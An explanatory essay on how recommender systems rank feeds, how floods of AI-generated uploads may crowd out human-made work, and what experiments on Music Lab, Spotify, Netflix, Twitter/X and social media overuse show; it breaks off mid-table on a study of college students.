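# AI-generated content, recommender systems and the discovery of human-made work

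## How a feed chooses what to show, and what crowding out means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, using data on that person and on others. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Before then, feeds were usually chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Recommender systems now fill TikTok's main page and choose much of what people see on YouTube, Instagram and X, along with many of the songs and books that online services show them.

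Since 2022, generative models have made text, pictures, music and video very cheap to produce, and people upload the results to these same services in bulk. Researchers disagree about whether this material makes distinctive human work harder to find or earn a living from. An older dispute is about how the ranking itself changes what people see and choose. Both disputes depend on a few details of how a feed is assembled.

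### From thousands of posts to one feed

Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains that companies want people to come back and look at advertisements, but cannot measure how a single post affects either goal. They use engagement as a substitute because they can record it immediately, though it can differ from what people say they want. The results also depend on which behaviour a platform measures. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with misleading or sexualised thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

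X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow its steps. As X (2026) describes them, the system first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts from the rest of the site that a model matches to the person's past behaviour. It drops duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted words. For each post that remains, a second model estimates the probability that this particular person will like it, reply to it, repost it, share it, linger on it, mute its author or report it, among other actions. A short formula turns those estimates into one number:

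score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set and adds up the results. The weights are positive for likes, replies and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of one person's feed, and the weights, invented for this example, are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for hiding the post. One post is a photograph of a handmade chair. The person has a 20% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of hiding it. The other post sneers at people who live in the countryside, where this person lives. The person has a 4% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of replying angrily and a 0.8% chance of hiding it.

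- Chair: (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.01) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.28
- Sneer: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) − (20 × 0.008) = 0.38

The sneer ranks higher, although the person is five times less likely to like it and eight times more likely to hide it. The formula has a single term for replies, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants an angry feed. The chair ranks higher if the reply weight is below 7.5; at a weight of 5, it scores 0.23 and the sneer scores 0.13.

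X's real weights follow the same pattern. On 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it uses to its public code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's analysis of that release, reports that a reply carried ten times the weight of a like, and copying the link forty times. Each weight multiplies the estimated chance that one viewer will take that action, so rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. The formula never counts the likes or reports a post already has, so people online were wrong to conclude from the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like that one report cancels 468 likes.

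Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that August that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", ragebait being posts meant to provoke. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported Bier's statement that X had since raised the reply weight for friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer saw no such change in their own feed. In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, comments and reshares to favour friends and family. According to the Knight Institute, posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead.

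The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the X user Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. Those posts may lose their reply points, but Mick could not confirm that the penalty is in effect.

The feed then adjusts the summed scores. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and no later one falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a last step spreads out similar posts. The author penalty stops one busy account from filling a feed, but it does little against an uploader who spreads the same output over a hundred accounts.

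### AI-generated content and "slop"

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model made wholly or largely. Studies differ on what counts as "largely", and new methods keep making the line harder to draw, so whether a work counts as human-made can depend on the study. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026), for example, describes explainer videos for which a language model writes a program that draws every frame, with no video-generating model involved. Zou's production team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video of this sort. It now makes three to five in a day, and Zou checks each one.

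"AI slop" is a disparaging name for mass-produced, low-effort AI-generated content. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace "slop" to about 1400, when it meant waste, and find it used on anonymous forums in the 2010s as an insult for lazy films. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a new sense for online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

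That wording allows for slop made by people, and researchers have not found a firm boundary either. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) gives typical features instead of a definition. Slop looks skilled but has little substance, takes almost no effort to make, and is made for mass distribution. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that readers can mistake human writing for slop, and that plenty of machine writing does not seem like slop to them.

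Users also disagree about the word "slop". Li and Banks read 516 Reddit posts and comments that used it. Most complained of defects such as merged limbs, broken plots or cruelty to animals, but some people enjoyed the clips, and some defended "high-quality slop". The sample probably overstates the hostility because it came largely from forums devoted to mocking AI content or to cringeworthy social media. The word is a poor category for measurement because it implies a judgment, and most studies relevant to human work count AI-generated content instead.

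### The test audience

A new post has no likes or replies for the model to learn from, so platforms first show it to a small test audience and give it more exposure if that group responds well. Zou and Xu, writing from experience in the trade, give about a hundred people for the first group and about five hundred for the next as an illustration. The simulated platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) uses the same sizes.

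ShareChat, an Indian video app that takes in about two million new posts a day, reserves slots in each feed so that new posts can reach a guaranteed minimum number of views. Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra (2024), in *Crafting Tomorrow*, found that posts that reached the minimum spread further afterwards than those that did not. Wang, Jiao and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, give a formula for the limit on such a minimum. If a platform divides T test showings equally among N new items, each item gets at most T/N.

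If a platform divides one million test showings equally among 10,000 new items, each gets 100. If another 10,000 items arrive, each gets 50. Even if the added items are worthless and every viewer swipes past them, they use up half the showings before the platform can detect this.

A platform also learns much less from 50 showings than from 100. Suppose 40% of viewers would finish one video and 30% would finish another. With 100 test viewers each, the second video comes out ahead about 7% of the time. With 50 each, it does so about 15% of the time. Some good work drops out at this stage through bad luck, and a flood of uploads makes that more likely even if nobody likes any of the added items.

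This holds only if the test budget is fixed and the platform does not filter the uploads, and either condition can fail. A platform can add test showings, but viewers then spend more of their time on untested items. In Zou and Xu's example, testing takes 10% of viewing time, so ten times the uploads at the same test size would fill the entire feed with untested items.

Filtering is the more common way out. At Pinterest, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, call it infeasible to test every upload, and they describe a program that picks the promising ones first. It scores each item as

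(αN + e) / (N + n)

where α is the engagement rate that a model predicts from the content, n is the number of showings so far, e is the number of engagements, and N sets how much the prediction counts. Take α as 5% and N as 100. An item with no showings scores 5%. After 50 showings and 10 engagements it scores (5 + 10)/150, or 10%. Items with the highest scores get tested, and an item leaves the pool once it has proved itself or clearly failed. Google's system gives less test traffic to unpromising items whenever uploads grow faster than traffic.

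With a filter like that, 10,000 bad newcomers might have very little effect on the original items. But the filter selects for likely engagement, and machine-made clips may score high on that. Zou and Xu illustrate this with a toy model of three test rounds under a fixed budget. Good items start at 5% of uploads. When uploads triple and all the added ones are built to pass the test, good items make up about 7% of those that reach the top round. Zou and Xu chose the parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them against platform data, so the 7% indicates only the direction of the effect.

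They also point out that when good uploads become rarer, a smaller share of the items that pass a test are good, and larger test audiences would not fix this. Suppose a test passes 90% of good items and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, about a third of the items that pass are good. If mass production cuts the good share to 0.05%, less than half a percent of the items that pass are good, even though the test is as accurate as before.

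### Five things people mean by crowding out

Crowding out happens when AI-generated work reduces the exposure, consumption, income or output of human-made work. People often argue about it using the share of machine-made items in the catalogue, because services can easily count uploads. Such counts are especially familiar from music services. A catalogue share does not harm anyone by itself, since most items in any large catalogue go almost unseen.

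A hypothetical music service shows how much the measures can differ. Each month 10,000 musicians upload one song each and divide a pool of $100,000 in proportion to listening. In the "flood" scenario, 10,000 machine-made songs arrive that nobody likes. Test showings are a tenth of all showings, and these songs take half of them before dropping in the rankings. New musicians get half the test audience they used to, and some give up. In the "trickle" scenario, only 1,000 machine-made songs arrive, but listeners love them, new subscribers join, and the pool grows to $150,000.

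| Measure | Before | Flood | Trickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the month's new songs | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Human share of exposure | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Human share of listening | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Income per human musician | $10.00 | $9.90 | $10.50 |
| Human songs uploaded the next month | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The flood looks far worse than the trickle when judged by the catalogue, but far less harmful when judged by listening. Musicians in the trickle lose almost a third of the audience's time but earn more than before. The flood mainly harms the people in the bottom row, whose songs never got a fair chance to be heard.

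The payment rule can also change the outcome. If the service split its pool equally among all new songs, the flood of songs would cut each musician's income to $5 while listening barely changed. This is dilution, a fall in the average return per item because the number of items grows faster than the money or attention they share. Dilution can happen without AI. TikTok set up a fixed fund of $200 million for American creators in 2020, and Zou and Xu cite one well-known creator whose pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined.

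According to a 2018 study cited by Zou and Xu, the top 3% of YouTube channels got more than 85% of the views. In a market this concentrated, average income can hold steady while newcomers lose nearly all of theirs. Average income is therefore the wrong measure if "distinctive human work" means the work of the next unknown musician.

### Showing that one thing caused another

Sales of human-made work can fall for unrelated reasons after AI-generated work arrives, such as a recession or a change of fashion. Researchers can rule out such causes with a randomised experiment. They assign people to two groups at random and change one thing for one group, such as replacing its ranked feed with a chronological one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the feed caused the difference.

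This works well for measuring effects on the people who read a feed, but less well for effects on the people who post to it. Viewers with the new feed and viewers without it usually draw on the same stock of posts. If the new feed makes a post popular in one group, the post also becomes more popular in the other, and the comparison understates the effect. Researchers can split the posts as well, so that each group of viewers sees only its own share. Google's engineers used such a design in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) to test a feed slot reserved for new uploads, and creators responded by uploading more. This directly links exposure to human output, though for a gain in exposure, not a loss. Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against splitting posts at Pinterest, partly because each viewer would then see a poorer selection.

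Researchers can't randomly assign image generators to countries or professions, so they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Suppose illustrators on a marketplace sold 100 pictures a month before the generators arrived and 80 after, while photographers on the same site went from 100 to 95. Illustrators' sales fell by 20, but 5 of those look like part of a general slump, which leaves an estimated effect of −15 pictures a month.

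The estimate assumes that illustrators would have lost the same 5 as the photographers if the generators had never appeared. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the months beforehand. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The generators also must not have affected the comparison group. If some customers bought machine-made pictures instead of photographs, the generators caused part of the photographers' loss too, and −15 understates the illustrators' loss from the generators.

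## How popularity rankings decide which songs succeed

Success in music was already very uneven before generative AI. *Rolling Stone* reported in 2020 that 90% of streams went to the top 1% of artists (cited in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, 2025). Those artists may have made the music that people liked best, but charts and recommendations may also have turned small early leads into very large ones. Sales figures cannot separate these explanations, because nobody can rerun a song's history.

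### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small music market and ran several copies of it at once. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, visited a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by bands they had almost certainly never heard of. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it for free.

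The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. People in the "independent" group chose songs knowing only the band names and song titles. In the other eight groups, separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, so differences between them came from chance and from people following one another.

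The researchers ran the whole design twice, with different visitors. The first time, the site showed the download counts but arranged the songs in a random order. The second time, it listed the most downloaded songs first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the results for the eight worlds:

| | Random order, counts shown | Most downloaded first, counts shown |
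|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. In the second experiment it was only 0.19 in the independent group, so people's own tastes produced a fairly even market. Sorting the list made every world more unequal than the most unequal world of the first experiment. The average coefficient rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50, roughly the gap in income inequality between France and Nigeria at the time.

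The hits also differed from world to world. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) describes data files in which the song "This Upcoming Winter" got 10 downloads in one world of the first experiment and 40 in another. The researchers measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both experiments, it was larger between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Sorting the list increased it by about 50%, though an increase that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

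Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's share of downloads in the independent group, where participants could not follow one another's choices. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible. Watts gave examples in a magazine article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007). The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random.

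"Quality" here means appeal to a particular group of people. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, the inequality was similar but different songs won. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of mostly young visitors, but it came fifth and sixth in the repeat's two worlds.

Music Lab was a much simpler market than a modern streaming service. It had 48 songs, no advertising and no discussion among friends. The researchers therefore expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, but they did not test this. The site also showed everyone in the same world the same list, which few large services do now.

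### How an early lead grows

The second experiment's numbers illustrate how a sorted list can make one of two equally good songs more popular than the other. Suppose 40% of the people who play song A download it, and the same is true of song B. Both start with no downloads in a list of 48 songs.

1. The first visitor happens to play A and downloads it. A now has one download and B has none.
2. The site moves A to the top. B is tied with the 46 other songs, so on average it appears around the middle of the list.
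3. Of the next 100 visitors, about 50 play the top song and about 5 play the one in the middle.
4. A gains 20 downloads and B gains 2. The score is now 21 to 2, so A keeps the top position for the next 100 visitors.

If the first visitor had clicked on B, the result would have been reversed. The same share of listeners liked each song, but a later visitor who sees 21 downloads for A and 2 for B might reasonably conclude that A is better. Even if everyone who played B had downloaded it, B would have gained only 5 downloads while A gained 20. Very good songs had a better chance on the real list than in this example, because a few downloads could move a song up several places and out of the middle.

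The download counts worked mainly by changing which songs people tried. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that social influence affected which songs people played, but not whether they then downloaded them. Good songs in the middle of the list did badly mostly because few people heard them.

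The effect may weaken when people listen to more songs. The older visitors in the repeat experiment played about seven songs each, twice as many as the younger ones, and their two worlds agreed more closely about which songs were good. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening helped people notice appealing songs.

In a further experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, though not for the market as a whole. Visitors who saw the inverted counts also downloaded fewer songs, about 1.1 each against 1.4 with unaltered counts, according to Salganik's data guide. An accurate ranking therefore helped people find songs they liked, though it also exaggerated small leads.

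### Does personalisation narrow what people hear?

The Music Lab list ranked songs by total downloads. With enough data, a recommender that ranks songs by each person's predicted response would treat songs A and B equally, because 40% of listeners download each. But B has very few plays, and with so few, a good song can look bad by chance. This is partly why platforms give new posts a test audience.

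Economists disagreed for years about the overall effect before they had good experiments. Some early studies found that online shopping moved sales away from the most popular products, while other economists argued that recommenders would concentrate sales on them. They disagreed partly because they used "diversity" to mean two different things.

A recommender can narrow what each person listens to while broadening what the group listens to. For example, four listeners might all play podcasts A and B until a recommender moves each of them to a different favourite, so that one plays only A, another only B, another only C and another only D. Individual diversity falls because each person now plays one show instead of two, but aggregate diversity rises because the group now plays four shows instead of two. A recommender that moved the listeners from these separate favourites to the same two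 hits would do the reverse.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, measured engagement and diversity in an experiment on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast there saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, and the other got ten that a neural network had picked from their music listening. The experiment comes close to directly testing personalisation against a popularity chart.

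Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90%, almost entirely by getting more people to try a podcast. Among people who listened to at least one, individual diversity across podcast categories was 11.51% lower with personalisation. Some of that gap may exist because personalisation brought in new listeners who might have sampled only one show, but the researchers also estimated a drop in diversity among people who would have listened either way.

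Aggregate diversity rose, with the category mixes of different listeners 5.96% further apart by the researchers' measure. Listening also spread across more shows, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Personalisation therefore made each listener's choices more uniform but moved some of the audience from the biggest podcasts to smaller ones. The shift to smaller shows matters more to people who make podcasts.

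The experiment could not reproduce the feedback loop that drove Music Lab, because Spotify calculated the recommendations beforehand and did not update them in response to plays during the two weeks. Spotify then took the shelf down for a while and later gave everyone the personalised version, and the differences between the groups faded quickly.

Holtz and colleagues note that Lee and Hosanagar's 2019 field experiment found the opposite pattern to the Spotify experiment, with aggregate diversity falling and individual diversity steady or rising. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while the Spotify figures of 11.51% and 5.96% are based on categories. This difference in measures cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because the Spotify experiment also found that plays of individual shows became less concentrated. The two experiments also used different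 algorithms in different markets.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated the feedback loop over 24 rounds. With data from Last.fm, a music site, individual diversity ended higher when simulated users followed recommendations more often. With data from Amazon, the change was mild. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that the Spotify result on individual diversity may not apply to other services.

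### Who gains when recommendations improve

Defenders of recommender systems say these systems help obscure work find its audience. A personalised system can show a documentary about lighthouses to the few thousand people who would love it, while a chart shows everyone the same hits. The Spotify result supports this, as does a newer and much larger experiment at Netflix.

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix's engineers released during the period. The improvements were not designed to favour less popular titles. All the authors worked at Netflix.

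The researchers split the catalogue by popularity into the top 5% of titles, the bottom 50% and the 45% between them. The improved system moved recommendations from the top group to the middle one, and viewing shifted the same way. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of all the titles' shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person watched rose by 1.2%. These changes are small, but they came from only two months of routine updates.

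The least-watched half of the catalogue gained very little. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it cannot confidently predict what someone wants. A better algorithm needs less data to make that prediction, which helps titles with a reasonable number of plays and a sizeable potential audience. Titles with almost no plays still provide too little data.

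Obscure work could still do worse without a good recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of replacing the company's system. Ranking by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and sharply reduce the diversity of what people watched, while picking titles at random would cut engagement by 16% and barely improve diversity. Netflix is also an easier case than an open music service, because its buyers have selected even its least-watched films, whereas a new musician can upload a first song without a buyer's approval.

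*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube Music ranking model that Google retrains continuously on the previous four weeks of listening. Familiar songs get plays, the plays go into the training data, and the next version ranks familiar songs highly again. A song released this week has no listening history, so the model gives it a conservative score even if the listener already follows the artist.

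The team tested six ways to break this loop, each for two weeks on the app's home page. Multiplying the scores of recent releases did not work because retraining cancelled the boost. Correcting the model for the advantage of appearing high on the screen made the mix of artists more diverse but did not help people discover new music. Methods that deliberately favoured songs whose predicted appeal was uncertain produced the largest gains for new releases. They also somewhat reduced engagement or diversity, so a service has to accept some loss in one of these to find out whether unfamiliar songs are good.

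Temporary exposure can have lasting effects, though. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended. According to the paper, the system had rarely shown celebrity videos to some of these users, so it had never learned that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more videos of that kind.

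The promoted clips probably succeeded where YouTube Music's boost failed because viewers liked them more than the system had predicted, whereas the music boost raised every recent release, good or bad. Celebrities are already well known, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about unknown artists. Still, a song that many people would love can miss its audience because the system underestimates its appeal, and a short period of guaranteed exposure might correct the error.

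## What engagement ranking selects and what users say they want

In the Spotify and Netflix experiments, a recommendation succeeded if people played more as a result. But people also click on things they would rather not have seen, so a system can predict behaviour accurately and still fill a feed with unwelcome posts. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare what engagement ranking selects with people's stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see when asked.

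### An audit of Twitter's timeline

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the home page for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each participant, hiding the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in one shuffled list. Many took part more than once, so the study has 1,730 sets of ratings.

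Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so comparing the algorithm's list with the chronological one helps separate the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow. The separation is imperfect because Twitter's algorithm had probably introduced people to some of those accounts.

Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the post made them feel. For political posts, they also said whether the author was attacking the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like this one, with "no" counting as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, give the averages:

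| | Chronological | Ranked by engagement | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Posts attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such posts, all topics (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
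| Reader wants such posts, politics only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how widely participants differ, so a gap of 0.47 standard deviations is about half the usual distance between one participant and the average. Hostile political posts became over a third more common, but that means roughly one extra hostile post each time someone opens the site, assuming about 30 posts per session, a figure Milli and colleagues take from another study. Ranked posts also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

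The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. Its political posts got more "yes" than "no" answers, but participants liked them less than the political posts in the chronological list. The audit is therefore weak evidence that people dislike ranked feeds in general, and better evidence that the algorithm's choice of political posts doesn't match what they want. It covers only one moment in each wave, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They also rated every post, while users normally scroll past most of them.

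### A feed built from people's own answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each participant, they sorted the roughly twenty posts the person had rated by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts.

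It also favoured the reader's own political side. Almost all the partisan posts that disappeared came from the other side. Attacks on the reader's side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The researchers largely avoided this by putting the less hostile post first when two had the same rating, instead of choosing at random. Hostility fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side than in the other two feeds. With only three possible ratings, ties are common, so a tie-breaking rule can determine much of what appears in the feed.

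Nobody used either of these feeds, and the researchers could choose from only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. A real platform could offer polite posts from the other political side that were missing from this pool. Milli and colleagues also point to an earlier study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the advantage of the user's own racial or religious group. The results may differ because people favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex but their own politics deliberately.

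### A newer audit of X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit, run after Twitter had become X. In September and October 2024, shortly before the presidential election, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users. They asked these users about their general values, such as tradition, caring and security, rather than about each post. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values in each post.

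The researchers then calculated the correlation between each person's values and those in the feed, which is 1 if the two rank the values identically, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the rankings are opposite. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication that the team registered in advance, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore appeared in both studies, while the correlation for Republicans was close to zero both times.

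This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' conclusion that ranking by engagement moves a feed away from what its reader would endorse, but it does not directly show that people disliked the posts. Someone who cares little about tradition may still enjoy a post about a village festival.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the algorithm to show people posts that conflict with their values. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People may reply to argue, and the algorithm may then show them more to argue with. In Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The direct evidence is thin, because only 6.8% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65, were replies. But X's former head of product also said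 that the reply predictor was the main cause of ragebait.

### One user with two selves

A company could make these mistakes even if it cared only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who ate them may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

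Their model treats each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user moves straight to the next one. The reflective self compares the value of viewing with the value of the time it takes, but it can end the session only when the impulsive self has lost interest.

In a simplified model, a person who continues with probability p after each item views an average of 1/(1 − p) items per session. Suppose a platform can show either woodworking lessons or prank clips, and each item takes 2 units of the viewer's time.

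- **Lessons:** each is worth 3, and p is 0.5. The session lasts 2 items, and the viewer gains 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.
- **Pranks:** each is worth 1, and p is 0.9. The session lasts 10 items, and the viewer loses 10 × (2 − 1) = 10.

A platform that maximises viewing shows the pranks, because 10 items is more than 2.

In practice, someone who lost 10 on every visit might stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by letting the reflective self decide whether to visit at all. In their version, a session has two parts. The reflective self first enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, where q is the chance that it still wants more after each one. The impulsive self may then prolong the session by p/(1 − p) items, which take time and add no value. Here p is only the chance that the impulsive self wants another item. If v is the value of an item and W is the value of the time it takes, then

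expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take the lessons again, with v = 3 and W = 2, and let q be 0.75. The results for different values of p are:

| p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 7 items and leave the user worse off by 2, so the user stays away. If a company made its content a little harder to put down each month, sessions would grow from 4 items to a peak of 6, at which the user gains nothing, and then the user would abruptly quit.

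Longer sessions can also benefit users. If p were 0 and better lessons raised q to 5/6, the session would again last 6 items, but the user would gain 6. Session length alone cannot show which of these happened. When content that is hard to put down is also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

The model makes two disputable assumptions. It treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, though someone may later be glad of an evening spent on impulse. It also assumes that users correctly predict whether a visit will be worth it. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

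### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) measured this kind of overuse in a 2020 experiment, described in *Digital addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which they counted as social media.

Researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that much of the earlier use was habit.

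Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits on their own apps, effective the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% used the feature, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which suggests that some of them expected to overuse their apps without it.

The researchers combined these results with an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. The estimated excess use varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

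People can overuse something and still benefit from it. The researchers estimated the loss from poor self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform, the value people get from it beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The group that received payments reported only slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations.

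*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found signs that people overlook how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This counts against the assumption that people will stay away from a platform that makes them worse off.

The study is limited because it took place during the pandemic and before short videos became so common. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. They did not change anyone's feed, so the 31% includes overuse caused by boredom, notifications and everything else, as well as by ranking. The experiment cannot show how much the platforms' design is to blame, which was the issue in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The March 2026 verdict in that case held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

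### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then asked about giving it up together with the other participating students at their university. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they would later draw an amount at random and make real offers based on the answers. The average user's answers were:

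| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Would need to quit if others were also getting offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

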